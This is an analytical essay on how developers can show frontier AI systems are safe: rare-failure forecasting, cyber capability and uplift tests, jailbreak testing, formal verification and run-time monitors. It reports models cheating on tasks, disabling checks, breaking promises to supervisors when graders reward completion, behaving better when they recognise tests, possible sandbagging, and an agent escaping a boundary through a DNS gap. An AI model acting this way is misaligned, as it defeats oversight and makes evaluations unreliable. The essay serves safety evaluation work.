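A developer can make its tests more realistic by drawing them from past traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts made this way with what happened after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Where the rate changed less, the simulation's estimate was more accurate than the old rate in only three of nine categories. Past traffic also lacks requests that people will make only once a model has new abilities, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

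The model changes too. Derek Jones (2025) quotes an exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in which Strigini defends RAND's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence. Strigini notes that the conclusion assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same. Strictly speaking, a developer that retrains its model every few weeks would have to start counting again each time.

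The bound on the failure rate assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a developer runs three million trials, made up of 1,000 basic requests with 3,000 variations of each. If the variations of a request all pass or all fail together, the developer effectively has 1,000 trials, and the bound is 0.3% instead of one in a million. Real test sets fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and the developer may not know where. Copies of a model also share its flaws. Using one copy to check another therefore creates a more severe form of the problem Butler and Finelli described, because the separate programming teams they discussed at least wrote different programs.

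Random trials measure how often ordinary use leads to failure, but an attacker looks for an input that works and then repeats or shares it. An attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a request, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against someone who can easily try again. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round its refusals). The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with one answer per request to 74% with 10,000. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 1% to 27%.

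These counts also depend on recognising every failure. If an automated judge misses half of the harmful answers, the developer needs twice as many trials with no detected failure to support the same claim.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers. They can often calculate how close a model came to failing, even when it behaved well, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer.

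Angell and colleagues use this to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. They reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version, so a harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many. It requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards the half-finished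 answers that look most likely to end in failure.

Both methods start from requests that someone has chosen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how likely a model would be to produce a given bad output on the worst request in a deployment much larger than the test. They calculated the probability *p* of that output for each test request and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer requests.

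Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.06% chance of producing the bad output and the worst in 1,000 has a 1.1% chance. Their scores are about −2 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 when requests become ten times rarer. The line reaches −0.5 for the worst request in 100,000, a probability of about 19%. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore produce no failures and still provide evidence that a serious one could occur later.

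Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000, extrapolating by up to almost three orders of magnitude. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error in those settings was a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high, 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

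These tests drew the evaluation and deployment requests from the same source, and nobody adapted requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, but they could not check this. Angell and colleagues later combined their own probability estimates with extreme value theory and predicted the worst case well on requests they had held back. Those requests came from the same pool of rewordings, so this too was a fairly easy test.

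Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real users' prompts that were labelled toxic in a public dataset. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

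Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare ones, no method of extrapolating from the test results will help.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. With gentler training on the toxic prompts, the improvement was about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier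 models have, and the method needs examples of the rare failures during training. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled thousands of longer replies to check for this and found no leaks, but a developer using the method would need to keep some checks out of training.

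## Controlled tests of what models can do and whether safeguards hold

If a developer can show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it does not have to estimate how often the model will cause one. Most of the evidence for such claims comes from controlled tests, which can also measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task and whether its safeguards withstand attack. But poor testing can also produce reassuring results, and recent models often recognise when they are being tested.

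### The argument from inability

Suppose an attacker can break into a power company's network only by finding flaws in unfamiliar software. If a model fails at the easier task of finding flaws in small practice programs, it cannot carry out the attack. It then doesn't matter whether the model would agree to help or whether its safeguards would stop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches this "inability argument" as a set of capability red lines, with evidence that the model does not cross them.

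In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and split it into smaller claims that a developer would have to support one by one. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. They put the threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably check a numerical one for frontier AI, and they leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

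The developer has to deal separately with familiar attacks and unforeseen ones. It cannot test for unforeseen attacks, so it needs evidence that it would notice them after release and respond. That means monitoring, a procedure for revising the argument, and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that an attack could do its damage before anyone notices, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the model's weights are public, the emergency plan fails because other people have copies.

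For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer needs to test only the easiest routes to serious harm, since a model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones. Outside experts should check the list, and governments may have to help because some methods of attack are secret.

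Nobody can test the model on real infrastructure, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string from the target system. The developer can then check the narrower claim that the model scores no higher than an apprentice would. To support this claim, it needs evidence that failing the exercises predicts failing against real infrastructure. It also needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them, because without those scores the pass mark has no basis. A developer in a hurry to release has a reason to choose tasks that its model does badly.

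The score then needs an independent review and evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability. When the expected attacker is sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools, build agent software around it and fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of the task. Testers should continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and extra effort brings little improvement. Even then, a government with a private collection of software flaws might train the model better than the testers could. The suggested remedy is to set the pass mark conservatively.

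At every level, the developer also has to claim that its list of attacks, or of ways a test can go wrong, is complete. The template leaves several of these claims as assumptions, and Goemans and colleagues say this uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for the approach.

### Whether current models leave room for it

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, developers mostly argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous capabilities. The strongest models are now too capable in cybersecurity for that argument to hold.

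Some of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Zero Energy, the hardest range the AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

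AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but not for predicting what the public version will do. Thesis9 notes that the simulation also had no security team watching, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. These limits matter for judging whether the model could break into a well-defended company. They do little to support an inability argument, because the developer would have to show that the model performs below the level of an apprentice.

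Irregular, which tests the security risks of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on individual tasks in both network attack and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular concluded that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

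That leaves some room for a claim of inability at the very top of the scale. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and when it released the model in September it said Astra met the threshold. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason for caution puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an inability argument requires.

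Benchmarks also become less informative as they age. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the difference may be because older flaws appeared in the training data. Even so, a developer could not cite a 39% success rate on new flaws as evidence that the model is unable to exploit them.

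Task tests like these can establish whether a model has reached a capability threshold if the threshold is defined by specific tasks and a score. They are better at showing that a model has reached the threshold than that it hasn't. A negative result also quickly goes out of date. One generation of OpenAI's models failed to solve AISI's range and the next solved it on every attempt, so a developer who argues that a model is below the threshold has to make the case again for each new model. That argument still works for weaker models and for dangers where the best models fail.

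### Comparing people with and without a model

A human uplift trial measures the danger more directly when a person would do part of the work. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the tools they would have had anyway, such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do on the same task. Such a trial could determine whether a model meets a requirement not to raise non-experts to the level of apprentices.

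Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and 10 succeed without the model and 15 with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14. If the requirement allows an increase of at most 10 points, this trial shows neither a breach nor compliance. A headline that the model made "no significant difference" would be accurate, but a developer that must prove compliance would not have done so.

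Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers may lack the determination of real attackers and that they work under different practical constraints. Recruiting more participants would not fix this. A trial in which people only chat with a model can also understate the danger, because a skilled attacker could turn the same model into an agent that does more than the attacker could alone. A model might also let people launch many more attacks without making the attackers more skilled, and a comparison of success rates would miss that increase.

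Goemans and colleagues warn that an inability argument is less credible without reliable uplift data. The question of how much a model helps a person is partly moot for networks like Zero Energy, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human involvement. Uplift trials matter more for biological weapons, where a person has to do physical work in a laboratory.

### Attacks on safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent people from using that ability. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks meant to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell to about a fifth of what it had been.

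This could show whether the model meets a requirement to refuse, say, 90% of a fixed set of attacks. It could not show that the model is secure, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Attackers using the public version would also face monitoring and, if OpenAI considered their accounts risky, stricter limits.

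Expert testers, unlike a fixed set of requests, can learn from each refusal and change their approach. OpenAI had testers inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks in Astra, fixed what they found, and checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The check on old jailbreaks has an obvious pass mark, since none of them should work, but it covers only attacks already discovered. For unknown attacks, a requirement has to specify how skilled the testers are and how long they get, as in the earlier example of a team with two weeks to escape a sealed environment.

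Testers also need to agree on how serious a successful attack is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks much as security engineers grade software flaws. The grade would depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. A regulator or developer could then forbid release while any known jailbreak above a certain grade still works. That rule would be much easier to check than OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

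Refusals are only one part of a developer's defences. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published with the Safe AI Forum in August 2026, identifies five practices that developers rely on against extreme misuse by people outside governments:

- filtering dangerous material out of the data a model first learns from
- further training after that stage, for instance to refuse dangerous requests
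- monitoring how people use the model
- restricting who has access
- evaluating the model before release

The review discusses the evidence for each of the five practices separately, along with its limitations. A good refusal rate is therefore evidence about only one of them, and does not show whether monitoring would catch the requests that got through. Evaluation differs from the other practices because it blocks nothing by itself. It is meant to inform decisions about whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards.

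Filtering training data has an unusual advantage, because a model that never learned something may be unable to help with it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download. Safeguards inside these models matter more because users can remove outside filters and monitoring. If the safeguard holds up when testers try to train the missing knowledge back in, the developer can return to an inability argument for that subject.

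Overall, the evidence is still fairly weak. *Second key update*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources on an update to the International AI Safety Report, reports that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring how to use test results for individual safeguards to estimate the risk that remains when the safeguards work together. A requirement that limits this remaining risk will need such a method.

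### What makes a negative result count

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better preparation. Refusals are one cause. If a tester left Astra's safeguards on and counted each refusal as a failure, a highly capable model would look incompetent.

The wording of the task can matter just as much. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that OpenAI shifted GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on a safety test by up to 74 percentage points by changing the purpose it gave the model for the test. That test measured the agent's behavior rather than its skill, but an unclear instruction could also skew a test of skill without the tester knowing.

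In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes published its first guidance on avoiding such errors. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses outside evaluators, who should define what they are measuring before they begin. For a negative result to persuade anyone else, the records it recommends would have to include:

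- which abilities the test covers and which it leaves out
- every prompt and setting the testers tried, including those they dropped, and what changed as a result
- how much reasoning the model could do, how many attempts it had and which provider ran it
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- complete logs, and the statistical uncertainty in the score

The network also wants evaluators to divide the test questions. They should use a handful to explore, typically 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they may tune their methods to the particular questions and report too high a score. For an inability argument, a score that is too high errs on the side of safety. The more dangerous error is to stop tuning too early and underestimate what the model can do.

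Evaluators should also read the logs for cheating. Models have found answers online or in files left in the test environment, and have disabled checks they would have failed. A high score obtained this way overstates the model's ability.

The guidance is useful but narrow. It covers automatic scoring of existing tests, mostly of capability, and excludes attacks on safeguards, uplift trials, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the special problems of testing agents. It would therefore not cover most of the evidence in this section, including AISI's cyber range. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no standard for when failing a task is good enough evidence that a model lacks a capability.

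The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will next give particular attention to agents. It also describes advice from the French institute, INESIA, that evaluators should first establish what decision their work will inform and what results would change it. A tester who follows that advice has partly defined an acceptance criterion.

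### When a model recognises the test

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In December, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

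A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most when it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

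Across peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a scoring flaw, and peralice thought it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, much of the apparent improvement was confined to tests that are easy to recognize as tests. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

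The more tests a model recognises, the more clean trials a tester may need. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises none of the tests, about 300 trials without misbehaviour would rule out a rate of 1%, by the rule in the previous section. If it recognises nine in ten, it misbehaves in only 0.1% of trials, and the tester needs about 3,000. If it recognises them all, no number of clean trials is evidence about ordinary use.

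Models can also respond to what they expect a grader to reward. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in a paper described by 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, while the company's leaders valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish the task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

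Models that know they are being tested do not always score better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved its score substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for one of persistence and push past a warning it would otherwise respect.

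A good score on a test of behaviour is therefore weak evidence unless testers know what the model thought the test was, and a bad score may also mislead. Success on a test of ability is more reliable evidence, because a model can't break into a network without being able to do so. When the model fails, the tester has to consider whether it did badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

### Replies to test awareness

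Testers can make their tests more like real work. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can show a model that it is being tested. Replaying past conversations, as in the forecasts described earlier, avoids some of these problems. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison goes further by checking test results against real use, and OpenAI has started tracking the gap between the two. Only a developer with access to data from real use can make this comparison, and only after people have begun using the model, so it cannot inform the decision about whether to let anyone use it.

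OpenAI also collects evidence outside formal tests by monitoring its models during training and while its staff use them, and by running auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra includes the model's written reasoning, where signs of test awareness often appear.

Apollo's experiment measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. The researchers put that information into training instead of the prompt because a model that read it in the prompt might have realised it was in a test. A large difference between copies trained on different information, such as 87% against 9%, is a reason to be cautious about good behaviour in any test with an obvious grader. The experiment used one promise-keeping task and an unfinished version of one model, so it does not estimate how often released models behave this way.

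A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses, but warns that a model may be aware without expressing it. Researchers could look for unexpressed awareness in the model's internal activity, but the network still considers measuring it an open research problem. A developer therefore cannot yet treat the absence of a signal as proof that the model was unaware.

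To address sandbagging, where a model hides an ability, Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on successful solutions. They argue that a sandbagging model would struggle to keep its score low through this training, so a score that stays low is better evidence of real inability. The method can fail if the example solutions do not suit the model, or if the model does not generalise from them to new tasks. In 2024 they thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Models now recognise tests so readily that a developer who argues a model is safe because it lacks an ability should not assume this is still true.

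## What mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification means proving that a program or machine meets a requirement written in mathematical terms. The proof covers every case its assumptions allow, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. A model that detects a test may also behave differently outside it. Engineers have formally verified small pieces of critical software, and some researchers want to do the same for advanced AI.

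### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. It argues that testing alone is too weak, because testers can miss serious failures and a hidden backdoor can be almost impossible to find without its trigger. It compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

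"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the level must never go above 100 cm. Once a minute, the AI decides whether to open the valve. A small program, the gate, keeps the valve shut for that minute if the level sensor reads more than 95 cm. The world model consists of four assumptions:

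- the level starts at or below 100 cm
- the sensor is never wrong by more than 3 cm
- an open valve raises the level by at most 2 cm a minute
- the level cannot rise while the valve is shut

If the sensor reads 95 cm or less, the true level is at most 98 cm, so opening the valve for a minute brings it to at most 100 cm. If the sensor reads more than 95 cm, the valve stays shut and the level cannot rise. A level that starts at or below 100 cm is therefore still at or below 100 cm at the end of every minute. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so it holds even if the AI is trying to flood the building.

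But the proof takes the four assumptions for granted. If rain can get into the tank, the level can pass 100 cm with the valve shut, even though the proof contains no mistake. Once an engineer adds rain to the world model, the proof no longer works, and the engineer will have to add something like an overflow pipe to the tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million per minute, the tank is guaranteed only about a 59% chance of staying safe for a year. Testing one tank to show that *ε* is that low would take three million minutes without an error, or nearly six years. The proof removes the uncertainty about the AI but not about the valve and the sensor. This is still a big improvement,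 because engineers can test thousands of identical valves at once, and a valve, unlike an AI, cannot recognise a test and behave better during it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part of a guarantee by its rigour. They rate verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated red-teaming that adapts to the system's answers is level 4. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. The tank proof reaches level 10 because a person can read and check it. Its specification is only level 3 out of 7 because it is a hand-written rule about one limited property. A level 7 specification would capture everything people might want in every context.

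### Objections to the proposal

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world model will usually be wrong. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a proof about the real world would also need accurate data about the world's starting state. He points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only whether its onboard software would run as designed, not whether the craft would land.

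Proponents reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. The tank model only limits how fast the water can rise, without predicting its level. A model can treat people the same way, by allowing them a wide range of actions, and the system must then be safe whichever they choose. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. These are good replies, but a more cautious model leaves fewer actions that can be proved safe. If the model allows for a person stepping in front of a household robot at any moment, the robot may have no provably safe action except standing still.

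Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker's model has to be accurate about only one route to harm, while a safety guarantee has to cover them all. They themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable.

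A second objection is that harm to people is hard to define formally. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what each user might do with the advice. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable system starts optimising for it. The earlier dispute about whether anyone can write a specification for a general-purpose model is especially serious here, because a proof needs a mathematical definition.

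Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Specifying a whole system can also be easier than specifying one of its parts. For example, an engineer can define a collision between cars without defining what it means for a neural network to recognise every object correctly. Still, some proponents accept that the approach suits chatbots poorly and would use it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

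It can be hard to prove that a system meets even a narrow specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that biological proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Whether he is right depends on the specification. A machine that refuses every sequence on a fixed list only has to compare strings of letters, but proving that it refuses everything dangerous would require knowledge that biologists do not yet have.

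The third objection is that proofs about large neural networks require too much computation. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases. This rough figure applies to proofs of narrow properties, such as whether a small change to an input can change the network's output. Such a proof would not show that an agent obeys its instructions, whatever the size of the network.

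Proponents expect AI to do much of the laborious work of finding proofs. They also suggest verifying something simpler than the network, such as the gate on the tank or ordinary code that does the network's job. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated tool extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program always adds correctly. But addition is far easier to specify than the work people give to frontier models.

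### What engineers have verified so far

The best examples of what proof can establish are pieces of software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). That is about 340 lines per person-year. CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into machine code, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

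Verified software has also withstood attack. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, expert attackers failed to break into the verified components of vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. A proof about a program's source code does not cover the compiler or the chip unless someone verifies those too.

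Control engineers routinely write formal specifications for tasks such as keeping a drone within a safe region or bounding the probability that a robot hits something. When the controller is a neural network, they can use a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system has the desired property. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme of the same name, Ammann explains that a second network can learn such a function when writing one by hand would be hopeless. Certificates are hard to find but much easier to check.

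### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. The same ability helps to verify software. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write code and prove it correct. Off-the-shelf models, weaker than today's, succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a version of the Rust language and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use.

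Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check it. This makes a proof an unusually good acceptance criterion, since the checker either accepts or rejects it, and an outside inspector can run the checker without relying on the developer's judgement. The inspector also needs evidence that the proof describes the machine in use. Ammann lists getting this evidence as an open problem when proofs pass between organisations.

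However, the benchmark started from existing specifications, so it did not measure whether AI can write the right ones. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a tank controller with a proof that the level never exceeds 100 cm. A controller that never opens the valve meets this specification but leaves the town without water. The engineer could add that the level must stay above 20 cm, but proving this would require another assumption about how fast water leaves the tank. When proofs take less work, such changes are easier to try, but the engineer still has to notice that one is needed.

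Ammann therefore expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. AI has made verification much easier but has helped less with validation. A proof also cannot settle the political question of how much risk is acceptable.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain has publicly funded research into how far this approach can go. The Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's outputs against a specification.

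The programme has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a 2025 ARIA interview, Dalrymple said he had stopped a competition to fund specialised AI systems because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and later cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

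ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. Its web page gives a total budget of £59 million and lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The cybersecurity call asks teams to build and verify a component in six weeks, then give an independent red team a week to break it. ARIA includes the red team because a specification may be incomplete or omit a real route of attack. This is a sensible check on validation, and six weeks would be much faster than the years seL4 took. But six weeks is a target, and *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA article about the call, treats it as an open question whether these methods can secure industrial software at a useful scale and speed.

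Success would also leave many cyberattacks possible. ARIA attributes only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to those that work purely through code. The rest comes from attacks that rely on other means, such as phishing or a compromised supplier. The programme also no longer aims to build agreement on gatekeepers for powerful AI, so good results in cybersecurity would not show that the original plan works.

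### Checking an untrusted model as it runs

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would rely less on proof about the world and more on ordinary engineering around the model. They consider aligning an opaque AI system intractable and want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted component, use an external mechanism to check its actions at run time, and add independent layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident.

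An established design for control systems switches to a simpler controller when something goes wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a version in which a monitor switches from a neural controller to a less capable but highly assured one if it detects an error. Other monitors check whether conditions still resemble those in the network's training data.

Engineers can also prove properties of the check itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a boundary program around an AI agent, with a machine-checked proof that the boundary enforces its policy whatever actions the model chooses. Relying on the proof requires trust in the policy, the proof tools and some connecting code, but not in the model or its training. The proof also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the boundary as modelled.

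That last assumption can easily fail. The OpenAI agent described earlier reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the DNS configuration. A proof that covered web requests but left DNS out of its model would have remained valid even as the agent reached the chatbot. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which proposes checking proofs while a system runs, warns that checking a step does not show that the premises about its environment are true or make the specification legitimate.

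Run-time checks work best when someone can specify what a bad action looks like. A check on an agent that books travel can enforce a spending limit and a list of approved sellers, but it cannot easily tell whether the agent chose the right trip. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for open-ended work such as programming, research or correspondence. Some harm also comes from systems that work as intended, such as one that helps a malicious user research a biological weapon.

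For such tasks the checker will often have to be another AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to differ in design from the model it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that requires testing the checker, and measuring rare failures again takes a large number of trials. There is also a risk that both models fail in the same cases.

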